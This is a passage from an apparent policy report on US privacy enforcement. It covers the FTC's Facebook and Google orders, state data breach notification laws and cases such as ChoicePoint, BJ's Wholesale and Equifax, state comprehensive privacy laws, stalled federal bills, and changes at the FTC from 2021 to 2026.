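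The FTC later had difficulty going further. At a hearing reported by the FTC (2024), Facebook's lawyer argued that the company had agreed to let the agency modify the terms of its first order, but not those of the replacement order.

### Seven years between the order and the fine

A company has to fail twice, and the FTC has to notice both times, before a serious fine is possible. Facebook's dates show how long that can take:

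| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Facebook makes some private information public |
| November 2011 | The FTC announces its complaint and a proposed order |
| August 2012 | The order becomes final |
| December 2012 | Facebook removes a warning about friends' apps from its main privacy page |
| April 2014 | Facebook says it will stop giving apps data about users' friends, but lets existing apps continue for a year |
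| March 2018 | The press reports on Cambridge Analytica and the FTC opens an investigation |
| June 2018 | The earliest date by which, the FTC alleges, Facebook had stopped sharing such data |
| July 2019 | Facebook agrees to pay $5 billion |

The fine came almost seven years after the order and nearly ten after the first conduct on the list. Legal procedure accounts for little of this delay, since the investigation and negotiations took 16 months. For more than five years before they began, from December 2012 to March 2018, Facebook was allegedly violating the order and the FTC did not act. Some of the developers who kept their access after April 2014 were still using it in 2018, and one developer who had kept access went on to collect voter data for Cambridge Analytica.

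Google's case, which took ten months, shows that punishing a second failure does not always take years. The FTC probably acted faster against Google than against Facebook because Google's violation was easier to see. Anyone with some technical skill could check which cookies Google had placed in their browser, while Facebook's arrangements with developers were mostly hidden inside the company.

The FTC had few people to look for hidden violations. Solove and Hartzog counted about 46 staff in its privacy division and wrote that the agency often learned of wrongdoing from consumers and journalists. Advocacy groups prompted the Lilly, Microsoft, Buzz and first Facebook cases, and reporters prompted the second Facebook case. This kind of enforcement can work reasonably well when a harm is small enough to survive twice, but not when the first failure is irreversible.

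### Why the outside assessments missed it

The 2012 order was supposed to solve the visibility problem with independent assessments every two years. Chopra wrote that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy programme while the violations went on. He blamed the incentives of assessors who are paid by the companies they check.

The assessor's task was also narrow. Solove and Hartzog write that in a typical assessment, the assessor describes the company's safeguards, explains why they suit its size and the sensitivity of its data, and certifies that they work. An assessor can do this by relying largely on what managers say. The FTC alleged that Facebook had not told its assessor that it was enforcing its rules on developers unevenly.

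Chopra opposed the settlement and so had a reason to stress the failure, but the terms the majority negotiated also suggest that the earlier assessments hadn't worked. Under the 2019 order, the assessor must gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. It reports to the board's privacy committee every quarter, and the FTC can approve or remove it. But as Chopra pointed out, the assessor still has no standard for how much data collection is too much.

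### Whether the settlements amount to law

Solove and Hartzog defend the system for more than its fines, arguing that the settlements work like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. A consent order legally binds only the company that signs it. But Chris Wolf, who led the privacy practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells, told them that he read every order as soon as it came out. He treated the complaint as a warning about what the agency considers illegal and the required programme as a guide to good practice.

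Solove and Hartzog think the standards became so specific over time that they resemble rules, and the cases partly support this. Lilly's security programme reappeared in Microsoft's order with outside certification added, and Google's privacy programme reappeared in Facebook's order eight months later.

One objection to this body of law is that judges took almost no part in making it. Solove and Hartzog counted more than 170 privacy complaints over some 15 years, of which only one had produced a judicial opinion by 2014, so hardly anyone outside the FTC had tested its theories. The orders could also be vague. LabMD later challenged its order in a data security case that the FTC had brought as an unfairness claim. According to Qing, the judges objected that the order held the company to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". That criticism could apply to many of the programmes in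 earlier settlements.

Critics also said that companies could not tell what the law required. The legal scholar Michael Scott wrote that the FTC's data security cases seemed "filed at random". Solove and Hartzog reply that the cases followed a predictable pattern, although a small firm without a privacy lawyer may have found it harder to see. In 2014 Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and his adviser Jan Rybnicek called for formal guidelines instead of the case-by-case method, though they were writing mainly about competition cases. The Mercatus Center, in *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases*, instead urged the FTC to move closer to a true common law approach.

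Penalties were also rare. In the same count, only one settlement, Google's, had led to a civil fine purely for breaking an earlier order under Section 5. Solove and Hartzog suggest that companies feared the long audits more than the money. Of 154 orders they analysed, 86 lasted 20 years. Facebook's conduct suggests that this fear was not enough to restrain a company whose growth depended on sharing data.

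### A company that promises nothing

The most basic weakness of this approach is that a company's legal exposure depends largely on what it promises. Nearly every large company had a privacy policy by 2014, so the FTC could reach most of them. But a company could lower its risk by promising less, or by disclosing everything in language that few people would read. In *After Notice and Choice*, Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, and her former colleagues Levine and Nguyen argue that the agency's reliance on disclosure left the public exposed while companies built up huge stores of data. They are defending their own record of using the FTC's unfairness authority more aggressively, but the settlements before 2012 give their argument plenty of support.

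Solove and Hartzog saw the problem too. They wanted the FTC to enforce consumers' reasonable expectations, regardless of the company's policy, and thought the agency already had the foundations to do this.

In May 2012 Facebook added a line to its main privacy page telling users that their friends' apps could receive their information. It removed the line that December, and the FTC made the removal part of its case. If Facebook had kept the line, more users might have found the separate page where they could opt out, and the deception charge would have been considerably weaker, but the apps could have gone on collecting the data of users who didn't opt out.

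## Data breaches and the laws that made them public

Facebook broke its first FTC order for years partly because outsiders could not see what app developers did with its data. Data theft was even harder to see. Until 2003, a company that discovered a theft of customer records usually had no legal duty to tell the customers. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) cites a survey for the FTC in which 56% of identity theft victims did not know how the thief had got their details.

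Companies had good reason to hide breaches, because admitting one lost customers' trust and put them at a disadvantage to competitors that stayed silent. In the 2002 edition of an annual survey of large corporations and government agencies by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, about 90% of respondents had detected a security breach in the past year. Only 34% had reported one to the authorities, according to CBS News' *Many Hack Attacks Go Unreported*. Of those that had not, 70% cited bad publicity as a reason, according to IT World Canada's *FBI: Cybercrime on the rise, but few victims report it*.

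### California's notification law

The first state law to require disclosure began as a late addition to another bill. In early 2002 Joseph Simitian, a new member of the California State Assembly, was drafting a bill to make websites post a privacy policy and follow it. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, he asked two lawyers whether he should add anything. Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a duty to tell people about unauthorised access to their data, though she called it a long shot. Chris Kelly, the other lawyer, expected strong opposition but thought Simitian could at least trade the clause away in negotiations. Simitian told this story at a 2009 symposium, which the Berkeley Technology Law Journal published as *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). His bill passed the 80-member Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum.

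On April 5, 2002, hackers broke into a California state database at the Teale Data Center that held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll details of about 265,000 state workers. The state did not discover the breach until May 7 or tell its workers until May 21. By then someone in Germany had tried to get into one worker's bank accounts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Break Into State Personnel Computers*, the database covered Governor Gray Davis and all 120 state legislators.

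One of those legislators, Steve Peace, chaired the Senate's privacy committee. He and Simitian agreed to sponsor identical notification bills, one in each house. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, told Peace in a June 2002 letter that his bill would cost Californians millions of dollars a year and would not reduce identity theft. But Peace's bill passed the Assembly 78–0 and the Senate 39–0 in late August, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1386* (2002), and Davis signed it on September 25. It took effect on July 1, 2003.

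The law requires state agencies and any business operating in California to tell residents when an unauthorised person has acquired, or probably acquired, their unencrypted personal data. The sponsors had won over most business opponents with concessions:

- a narrower definition of personal information;
- an exemption for encrypted data;
- permission to delay a notice while police investigate;
- cheaper forms of notice when letters would cost too much;
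- a ban on extra requirements by cities and counties;
- six extra months to prepare.

Mulligan had suggested the clause about six weeks before the Teale breach, which then gave lawmakers a reason to vote for it. Simitian thought it helped enormously that every legislator had just received a late notice. Many Republicans also liked the chance to rebuke a slow state bureaucracy. The change from 41 votes to unanimity somewhat overstates the effect of the breach, because Simitian's first bill had also regulated privacy policies.

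### ChoicePoint

The California law soon exposed a breach at ChoicePoint, a data broker near Atlanta that sold Social Security numbers, credit histories and other personal information to more than 50,000 businesses. Thieves became customers by posing as small businesses. The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint approved applicants who lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as their business addresses. Some applicants reportedly used public fax machines to send several applications for supposedly separate companies. Law enforcement subpoenas had alerted ChoicePoint to fraud going back to 2001, but the FTC said the company did not tighten its checks.

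ChoicePoint disclosed its breach in February 2005 because the California law required it to notify residents of that state. No other state had such a law in force. The company had already known about the breach for more than four months, according to Fox News' *ChoicePoint to Pay $15M in Customer Data Theft Settlement*. The first count of people affected was 145,000 nationwide, and it later rose to more than 163,000. The FTC linked at least 800 cases of identity theft to the breach. Simitian had hoped the law would have this kind of effect outside California, because a company with a national database would find it awkward to warn only its Californian customers.

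In January 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay $10 million in civil penalties, the largest in the FTC's history at the time, and $5 million to compensate consumers. The FTC could fine ChoicePoint without an earlier order because it brought charges under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers the sale of credit histories. It also charged the company with deception for claiming to put every customer through a "rigorous credentialing process". The settlement required ChoicePoint to verify its customers' identities, visit some of their premises, run a security programme and pay for outside audits every two years until 2026.

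According to a commentary on the privacy training site TeachPrivacy, a disclosure law made the settlement possible. This seems right, since neither the people whose records ChoicePoint sold nor the FTC could easily have learned of the fraud without it. Law enforcement already knew about some of it, but that had not led to an FTC case.

### How the laws spread

Legislators in at least 35 states introduced notification bills in 2005, and at least 23 states had passed one by January 4, 2006, according to a count that TeachPrivacy quotes. Romanosky and colleagues recorded when the laws took effect:

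| Year | States with new laws in effect | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 (California) | 1 |
| 2004 | 0 | 1 |
| 2005 | 8 | 9 |
| 2006 | 19 | 28 |
| 2007 | 8 | 36 |
| 2008 | 6 | 42 |
| 2009 | 3 | 45 |

The remaining five states followed by 2018. For the laws whose dates Romanosky and colleagues could find, the median time from a bill's introduction to its taking effect was about nine months. They also found that states with more identity theft did not adopt laws sooner, so the amount of local harm does not explain the timing. A better explanation is that ChoicePoint and other well-publicised breaches brought the subject to every legislature's attention at once, when California had already written a law and shown that businesses could operate under it. Romanosky and colleagues cite older research on how states copy one another, which found that legislators have trouble opposing a policy once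 it looks like something every state should have.

The laws share a basic design but differ on when companies must give notice and how large the penalties can be. At least 25 of the 45 required notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably acquired the data, while others required it only if harm was likely. Arizona and Arkansas capped civil penalties at $10,000, Connecticut and Idaho at $25,000, and Florida at $500,000. The law of the customer's home state applies, so an Oregon shop that loses a Californian's data has to follow California's law.

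Congress held at least four hearings on the subject in 2005 but did not pass a general notification law. Advocates did not necessarily want one. The TeachPrivacy commentary warned that a weak federal law would preempt, or override, stronger state laws, and said that data brokers favoured the bills before Congress.

### BJ's Wholesale and security without a promise

Notification laws required companies to disclose breaches, but most did not specify how to protect data. The FTC could act against ChoicePoint because the company had made claims about its safeguards and a specific statute covered its credit reports. It needed another approach for an ordinary shop that had made no promises about security.

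It found one in a case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of 150 warehouse stores with about 8 million members. Thieves had made counterfeit copies of credit and debit cards used at BJ's and bought millions of dollars' worth of goods. The FTC alleged that BJ's:

- did not encrypt card data that it sent or stored on its stores' computers;
- kept the data for up to 30 days, in violation of bank rules, even when it no longer needed it;
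- left the files open to anyone who knew common default passwords;
- did not use readily available tools to block unauthorised wireless connections;
- did not do enough to detect intruders or investigate its own security.

The FTC argued that these failures together met the test for unfairness, without alleging a broken promise. *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* (2005), a note by the law firm Kelley Drye, described the case as the first under Section 5 based solely on a lack of proper safeguards. The commissioners voted 5–0 for the settlement, which required a security programme and outside audits every two years for 20 years.

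On June 16, 2005, the day the FTC announced the settlement, the agency's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, told a Senate committee that Section 5 requires companies holding sensitive data to have procedures to secure it if failing to do so is likely to cause substantial injury. Arnold & Porter's *Recent FTC Enforcement Activity and Congressional Testimony* (2005) reported both events. A company could read them as setting a new national standard for data security, although neither Congress nor the FTC had written one into a statute or rule.

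The case also shows why this kind of enforcement was easier in data security than in other areas of privacy. The losses were financial and could be measured. Banks had to cancel and reissue thousands of cards, and by May 2005 they and others were claiming about $13 million from BJ's. Someone whose browsing history a company has sold without permission usually cannot show such a loss.

### Wyndham and LabMD

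Because companies kept settling, no federal appeals court ruled on the FTC's authority over data security until 2015, when the Third Circuit decided the Wyndham hotel case. Wyndham disputed that authority and argued that the FTC had never given companies fair notice of the security it expected. The court rejected both arguments, according to Qing. After the ruling, it became much harder for a company to argue that the FTC had to publish detailed rules before bringing a security case.

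In 2018, the Eleventh Circuit cancelled the FTC's order against LabMD as too vague. The court objected that the order relied on an undefined standard of reasonableness and did not tell LabMD to stop any specific act. Both objections concerned how the FTC had written the order, so the ruling did not settle whether careless security can be an unfair practice.

The two rulings are compatible. The FTC may charge a company with unreasonable security, but its order must spell out what the company has to do. This is harder in an unfairness case than in a deception case, where the company's own promise supplies much of the standard. To enforce reasonable care, the FTC has to define it one company at a time.

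### What notification achieved

Notification can reduce harm in two ways. People who receive a letter can close accounts or freeze their credit, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their name because lenders can't check their files. Companies that want to avoid sending these letters may spend more on security. Schwartz and Janger (2007) argued in *Notification of Data Security Breaches* that the laws focused too much on punishing companies through their reputations and that limiting the damage after a leak was also an important purpose.

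Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti tested whether the laws reduced identity theft. They obtained monthly counts of identity theft reports to the FTC through a freedom of information request and grouped them into half-year periods from 2002 to 2009, for 800 observations across the 50 states. Because the laws took effect at different times, they could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. They controlled for each state's usual level of identity theft, any national trend, income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, and related laws, such as those on credit freezes.

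Romanosky and colleagues estimated in their published paper that a notification law reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. In an earlier version, they estimated a reduction of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%, and valued it at about $87 million a year. The laws worked mainly for a short time after they took effect, and stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on thefts reported by victims. A new law might make people more aware of identity theft and so more likely to report it, which would hide some of the law's benefit. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and their result held. It is also unclear what the 6% figure measures. The researchers describe it as a fall in breach-related identity theft, but the earlier version of the study counted identity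 theft of every kind. They cite an estimate that breaches cause up to 35% of known cases. If the whole 6% fall came from those cases, the laws would have prevented at least a sixth of them, which seems high given how few people act on the letters.

Fewer than 10% of the people in the ChoicePoint breach used the free credit monitoring they were offered. In a survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored a breach letter. Breaches also did companies little lasting financial harm. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, yet a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%. One study found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a breach, and that the fall did not last.

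Later research suggests that a law's design affects how well it works. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before its law changed. Laws that only required companies to tell consumers reduced identity theft reports by about 3–5%, and so did giving consumers a right to sue. Requiring companies to tell a state regulator as well reduced reports by about 10%, as did covering encrypted data. But laws that required notice even of low-risk breaches increased reports by about 5%, perhaps because people who receive many letters stop reading them or become more likely to report thefts.

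California's original law did not require companies to notify regulators. Simitian had called for the state to receive copies of the notices, and a 2011 amendment required companies to notify the attorney general, according to EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011). Some recent AI laws similarly require developers to report serious incidents to a government office.

Researchers disagree about whether the laws also led to fewer breaches. Greenwood and Vaaler, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant fall, especially among companies that relied on sensitive customer data. It also found that companies under these laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and fix weak controls. The question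 is hard to settle because the laws bring hidden breaches into the statistics, so the recorded number can rise while the true number falls. There is good evidence that the laws made breaches visible, and fairly good evidence that they slightly reduced identity theft.

### Equifax

The Teale breach affected 265,000 people, and California had a new law within five months. The ChoicePoint breach affected 163,000, and more than 20 states passed laws within a year. In September 2017 Equifax, one of the three big credit bureaus, disclosed a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people, around 900 times as many as at ChoicePoint. Most of them had never chosen to do business with Equifax. If larger breaches reliably produced stronger laws, this one should have produced a very strong law.

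Equifax agreed in July 2019 to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the states. Congress had made credit freezes free in 2018, which helped people protect themselves. But it did not pass a general privacy or data security law, even though news of Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data broke six months after Equifax disclosed its breach.

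Some of the explanations that fit California in 2002 do not explain why Congress responded differently. Congress had plenty of draft privacy bills, and many of its members were probably victims too, given how many Americans the breach affected.

A better explanation is that the earlier breaches had exposed a narrow gap in the law. Companies did not have to tell victims, and a short bill could require that without regulating how they ran their businesses. By 2017 nearly every state required notice, so Equifax had to disclose its breach. The remaining questions were much harder: how good security must be, who should enforce it, whether victims could sue, and whether a federal law should override state laws. A big breach could make those questions more urgent, but it did not settle them.

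Other large breaches also tested the idea. Yahoo's 2013 breach affected all 3 billion of its accounts, and Marriott's, disclosed in 2018, affected up to 500 million guests. Federal notification duties still grew only by sector, and Kesari lists rules for health data, critical infrastructure and publicly traded companies. Congress passed the critical infrastructure law in March 2022, 15 months after news broke that hackers had used SolarWinds software to get into US government agencies. The hackers had gone unnoticed there for months. Other attacks, including one that shut down a major fuel pipeline in 2021, also built support for the law. As in California twenty years earlier, the government had been among the victims, and lawmakers chose a duty to report breaches over a general standard for preventing them.

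## State privacy laws and the FTC's attempt to regulate data use itself

By 2018, companies had to disclose data breaches and keep their privacy promises, but outside a few areas such as children's data and credit reports, they could use personal data as they liked. Since then, some states and, for about four years, the FTC have tried to limit what companies do with data, regardless of what their privacy policies say.

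Suppose the maker of a recipe app sells records of what its users cook. Under the deception standard, the sale is unlawful only if the maker misled users about it. A limit on data use would make the sale unlawful even if the privacy policy clearly described it, because the app can show people recipes without selling their records. Most state privacy laws fall in between, allowing the maker to sell the records until a user opts out and requiring consent in advance only for sensitive data, such as health details or precise location.

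Small differences in wording can decide whether a privacy limit restricts anything. Privacy bills often require data minimisation, which means a company may collect only the data it needs. A bill that House Republicans introduced in 2026 measures that need against the purposes the company has disclosed (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026), so a company could loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. In September 2026, Delaware's governor signed a stricter law that bars companies from selling sensitive data unless the data is "strictly necessary" for a product or service the consumer requested (MediaPost, *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data*, 2026).

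### California's ballot initiative

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law (one that covers most kinds of personal data across most industries) because its voters were about to vote on one themselves. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a campaign to put a privacy law on the November 2018 ballot. His supporters were collecting signatures when the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March, and they submitted more than 600,000, far more than they needed.

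Technology companies disliked the proposal, which would have let people sue over violations. They also had reason to worry that it was a ballot initiative, since California's legislature usually cannot change a law that voters have passed without asking them again. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed a similar law by June 28, the last day he could withdraw it. Legislators wrote one in about a week and passed it unanimously, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on the deadline.

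The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see the data a company holds about them, have it deleted and tell the company not to sell it. Residents can sue only over certain data breaches, which was the main concession to business. The act took effect in January 2020. That November, voters passed a second initiative from Mactaggart, which created a state privacy agency and made it harder for the legislature to weaken the act.

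The deadline explains how quickly the law passed better than Cambridge Analytica does. The scandal probably helped the campaign, but Mactaggart had started it the year before. If legislators had missed the deadline, a stricter law would have gone to the voters, whereas Pitofsky's 1998 deadline for self-regulation had passed without consequences.

### How other states followed

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists the states that passed privacy laws up to 2025 in its *US state privacy laws overview*. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026) adds four more for 2026.

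| Year | States passing a comprehensive law | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 |
| 2019–2020 | none | 1 |
| 2021 | Colorado, Virginia | 3 |
| 2022 | Connecticut, Utah | 5 |
| 2023 | Delaware, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas | 12 |
| 2024 | Kentucky, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Rhode Island | 19 |
| 2025 | none | 19 |
| 2026 | Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Vermont | 23 |

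The law blog Byte Back (2026) counts 24 state privacy laws. The extra state is probably Florida, where most of the law applies only to companies that have at least $1 billion in annual revenue and are in certain lines of business, such as online advertising or app stores. Nineteen laws were in force from January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Indiana, Kentucky, and Rhode Island Enforce New Privacy Laws* (2025). Louisiana's and Oklahoma's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Alabama's on May 1, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*.

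Breach notification laws reached 45 states within six years of California's law taking effect, while fewer than half the states have passed a comprehensive privacy law in eight years. Companies have more reason to fight a privacy law because it affects how they make money every day, while a breach law adds one duty that applies only after a breach.

In Massachusetts, for example, the House passed its version of a privacy bill by 146 votes to none on June 4, 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. The Senate rejected the House's text, and the two chambers appointed negotiators. The bill was not yet law in early December. *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, an ACLU of Massachusetts campaign page, blames lobbying by technology companies and asks legislators to include a right for individuals to sue.

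With few exceptions, the state laws also keep to the older approach of notice, consent and individual rights, as Angel finds in *From Privacy to the Data Economy*. The clearest exception is Maryland's 2024 law, which strictly limits what companies may collect, tightly restricts sales of sensitive data and bans targeted advertising to minors. Delaware followed in part in 2026. California's governor vetoed a similar restriction because he considered its "categorical ban" on selling and sharing sensitive data "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

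Enforcement lagged behind the statutes. In *U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025*, a review for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Francis, Hales and colleagues (2026) recall finding only three public enforcement actions in 2024 under all the comprehensive laws. They count fifteen for 2025, though five of those were Texas lawsuits against television makers that cited the state's privacy law only as a warning. California reached its first settlement under its act in 2022, four years after passing it. In many states, the authorities first had to give a company a chance to fix the problem. Connecticut fined the ticket seller TicketNetwork $85,000 only after it failed to do so.

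One California case shows how a state can enforce a limit on data use. Healthline, a health publisher, allegedly told advertisers the titles of articles people had read, including one for readers newly diagnosed with HIV. State regulations limit the use of personal data to what a consumer would reasonably expect, and the state argued that no reasonable reader would expect this. Healthline paid $1.55 million to settle, but the state had also accused it of ignoring people's opt-outs and offering a cookie banner that did not work, so the settlement does not show whether the argument about expectations would have succeeded alone.

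### Why Congress has not passed a general law

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in July 2022 by 53 votes to 2. The bill never got a floor vote, and Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, attributes the repeated failure of such bills to two disputes:

- **Preemption.** Businesses want one national standard to replace the state laws. Supporters of strong state laws want a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.
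- **Private lawsuits.** Consumer advocates want people to be able to sue, because regulators can pursue only a few cases. Businesses fear class actions over technical mistakes.

The 2022 bill was a compromise on both state preemption and private lawsuits. It would have displaced most state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions, and given people a limited right to sue after a delay. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it did not guarantee the protections her state already had. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

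Cantwell then negotiated a second bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, with the House committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and they released it in April 2024. In June the committee cancelled its vote on the bill shortly before it was due to start, after Republican leaders opposed it. IAPP's *US Republicans introduce latest comprehensive privacy legislation* describes both bills as bipartisan efforts across the two chambers, so agreement between senior members of both parties was not enough to pass either one.

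The current proposal has less support from Democrats. Representative John Joyce introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026, after 15 months of work by an all-Republican group. The bill would let people correct or delete their data and opt out of its sale, targeted advertising and some automated decisions. It would require consent for processing sensitive data. It would also replace all state laws on the same subjects and give individuals no right to sue. According to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*, the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and its drafters point out that the typical state law does not allow private lawsuits either.

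At a hearing in June 2026, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the SECURE Data Act would end Maryland's protection against the sale of sensitive data and Californians' right to have every data broker delete their data with a single request. He said it would even override state breach notification laws. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC described the bill's approach as "notice and collect", according to IAPP's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, but the committee had announced no plans for a subcommittee vote by early June, the Miami Herald reported. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

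Each new state privacy law gives companies another reason to want a single federal standard, but it also makes a federal law harder to pass, because more members of Congress have a home-state law to defend. Five states had passed privacy laws when the 2022 federal bill failed, and 23 have now.

Congress has found it easier to agree on narrower subjects. In 2024 it restricted data use itself on national security grounds, barring data brokers from selling sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. In June 2026 senior House members of both parties agreed on a children's online safety bill with privacy and data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

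### The FTC under Lina Khan

In April 2021, two months before Khan became chair, the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main method of getting money back for consumers. Lower courts had ordered a payday lending business to pay about $1.27 billion under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions in federal court. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC, the justices ruled unanimously that the section does not allow courts to order refunds or the surrender of profits. The FTC can still seek refunds when a company has broken one of its rules. Otherwise, it must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

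Most privacy settlements had never included refunds, so the ruling affected privacy mainly by giving the agency another reason to write rules. Ben Wiseman, who ran the FTC's privacy division, gave this reason in an interview with The Record, *A top FTC official on the consumer privacy message*. He added that separate cases might not be enough to fix a market-wide problem.

Under Khan, meanwhile, the FTC relied more on unfairness claims and wrote orders that banned particular uses of data. She told Swift (2025), in *Khan, former FTC officials say they left 'durable blueprint' for digital privacy*, that she wanted to drop the idea that consumer protection is mainly about stopping companies from lying. In early 2024 the agency accused the data broker X-Mode of selling location records that showed visits to medical clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters, and its order barred the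 company from disclosing such data.

By mid-2024 the FTC had also ordered companies in about eight cases to delete improperly obtained data and the products they had built from it. About 17 orders required companies to collect less data. That year the agency claimed for the first time that marketing an anonymous messaging app to teenagers was unfair in itself, and its order banned NGL, the app's maker, from offering it to them.

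The data broker Kochava fought the FTC in court instead of settling. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the agency's claim that selling people's location data was unfair. Khan and her former colleagues say the ruling directly rejected the view that privacy harm requires a later loss, such as identity theft. The ruling was important, but it only allowed the case to proceed.

Angel dates the change in thinking earlier than Khan and her colleagues do. After reading 112 FTC documents from May 2018 to January 2025, she traces it to 2019 and to Commissioner Slaughter, who dissented from the Facebook settlement that year. Such documents are better evidence of when officials changed their arguments than of why. If Angel is right, the agency's new approach took about two years to go from a minority view to official policy, and it needed a change of leadership.

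### The 2022 rulemaking

In August 2022 the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to ask the public whether the agency needed new rules on data security and "commercial surveillance", its term for the collection, analysis and sale of consumer data. The notice proposed no rule and was only the first step in the FTC's slow rulemaking procedure.

The agency received about 11,000 comments. When Khan left in January 2025, 29 months after the notice, it had not published a proposed rule or held the hearings that would have come next. Angel considers the proceeding defunct. A faster start might not have led to a final rule, since opponents could have used every later step to delay it until the presidency changed hands.

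### What changed in 2025

President Trump made Andrew Ferguson chairman in January 2025 and in March dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Republican commissioner Melissa Holyoak resigned in November, leaving two Republicans and no Democrats to dissent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

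The FTC kept some of its privacy work and dropped or reduced other parts, according to a review of 2025 on the legal site Mondaq:

| Kept | Dropped or reduced |
|---|---|
| Children's privacy, including a $10 million penalty against Disney over videos on YouTube | Novel theories under Section 5 |
| Data security, including a settlement over a breach that affected more than 10 million students | Attention to companies' use of personal data to train AI models |

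Most of the FTC work that survived the change in leadership rests on a specific statute or on a kind of harm that both parties already recognised. Location data is the main exception. The new leadership finalised the order against General Motors, and Ferguson and Holyoak had supported the legal theory behind the Kochava case. In December 2025 the new leadership also set aside a settlement order against Rytr, an AI writing company, a year after the order took effect.

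### A failed fiction, or an agency that exceeded its mandate

Wiseman called notice "a fiction" if it means sifting through hundreds of thousands of pages of privacy policies. He also doubted that people can meaningfully consent to practices they know little about when they cannot avoid living online. The evidence that policies became longer and harder to read supports him. So does a remark by Representative Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, who said at the June 2026 hearing that he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes".

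Ferguson argues that the FTC enforces the law and is not a regulator, so Congress must decide how far its authority extends. Two Republican commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, had made a similar argument when they voted against the 2022 notice. They could cite a Supreme Court ruling from that June, in a climate case, that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political importance. A broad rule on commercial surveillance might well have failed that test.

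The two positions are compatible, because notice and choice can be a failure without the FTC having the power to replace it. Khan's strongest reply is that she used powers already "lying on the books", since Congress wrote the unfairness test into law in 1994 and told the agency how to make rules. This is convincing for individual cases such as X-Mode, where the alleged harm was serious and people could not have avoided it, but weaker for a rule covering most of the economy. The FTC never proposed such a rule, so no court has decided whether it has the authority to make one.

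## How long the delay was and which conditions ended it

The FTC settled its first internet privacy case two months after it told Congress that self-regulation was falling short. Twenty-eight years later, Congress has not passed a general privacy law. The length of the delay therefore depends on which step counts as enforcement.

Regulatory assertiveness means that a regulator uses binding duties and penalties that do not depend on what a company has promised. This is narrower than enforcement in general, because it excludes an order that punishes a company only for breaking its own privacy policy, even if the order lasts 20 years. A duty without a penalty meets only half of the definition.

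### Measuring the delay

June 1998 is a reasonable starting date for the count because the FTC concluded that month, after a three-year privacy initiative, that industry's efforts "have fallen short of what is needed to protect consumers". After that, the government could not say it was unaware of the problem. Starting in 1973, when a federal report first listed the fair information practices, would add 25 years to every figure. Starting in May 2000, when the FTC first asked for a general law, would take about two years off the later figures.

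| Step | Date | Time since June 1998 | Did it depend on a promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First settlement with an internet company (GeoCities) | August 1998 | 2 months | Yes |
| Security standard that applies without a promise (BJ's Wholesale) | June 2005 | 7 years | No |
| Multimillion-dollar fine for breaking an order (Google) | August 2012 | 14 years | Yes |
| Comprehensive state privacy law (California) | June 2018 | 20 years | No |
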